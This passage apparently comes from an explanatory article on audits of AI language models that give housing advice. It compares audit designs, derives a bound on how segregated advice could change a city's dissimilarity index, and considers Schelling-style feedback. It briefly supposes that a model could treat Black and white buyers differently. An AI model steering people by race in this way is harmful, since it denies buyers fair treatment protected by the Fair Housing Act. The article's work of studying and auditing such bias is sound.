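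This doesn't contradict the earlier audits, because the designs differ. Lo's models could not choose where to search, they received names instead of a stated race, and they were newer. The listings also came mostly from expensive areas, which left less room for steering. The recommended homes were in tracts with a median household income of about $158,000, compared with $82,000 for the typical New York tract. Lo proposes testing the same requests with a fixed list, a list the model retrieves itself, and no list, which would show whether selecting the homes in advance prevents steering.

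### Why advice is not residence

All of these audits used invented home-seekers, so nobody moved. A real user might ignore the advice, find nothing affordable in the recommended area, or lose a home to another applicant. A user who did follow the advice would live in only one of the five places on the list, so an auditor who counts all five assumes that the user is equally likely to choose each one.

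Even if people followed the advice, its D would not become the city's. Suppose that the same share, f, of each group moves where a model recommends. The new value then has an upper limit:

D of the city ≤ f × D of the advice + (1 − f) × D of everyone else

If one household in twenty follows a model's housing advice and the dissimilarity index (D) among the rest is 0.60, the city's D can't exceed 0.62, even if the advice is completely segregated. If the advice has a D of 0.30, the city's D can't exceed 0.585. A model could therefore treat Black and white buyers differently and still slightly reduce segregation in a segregated city. The difference in treatment could still be unlawful, because the Fair Housing Act protects the buyer who receives the advice.

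The limit assumes that everyone else stays where they are, but in Schelling's model each arrival and departure changes the neighbourhood for others, who may then move as well. An audit of advice can't measure that response, because doing so would require knowing where users went, whom they replaced and what their new neighbours did next.
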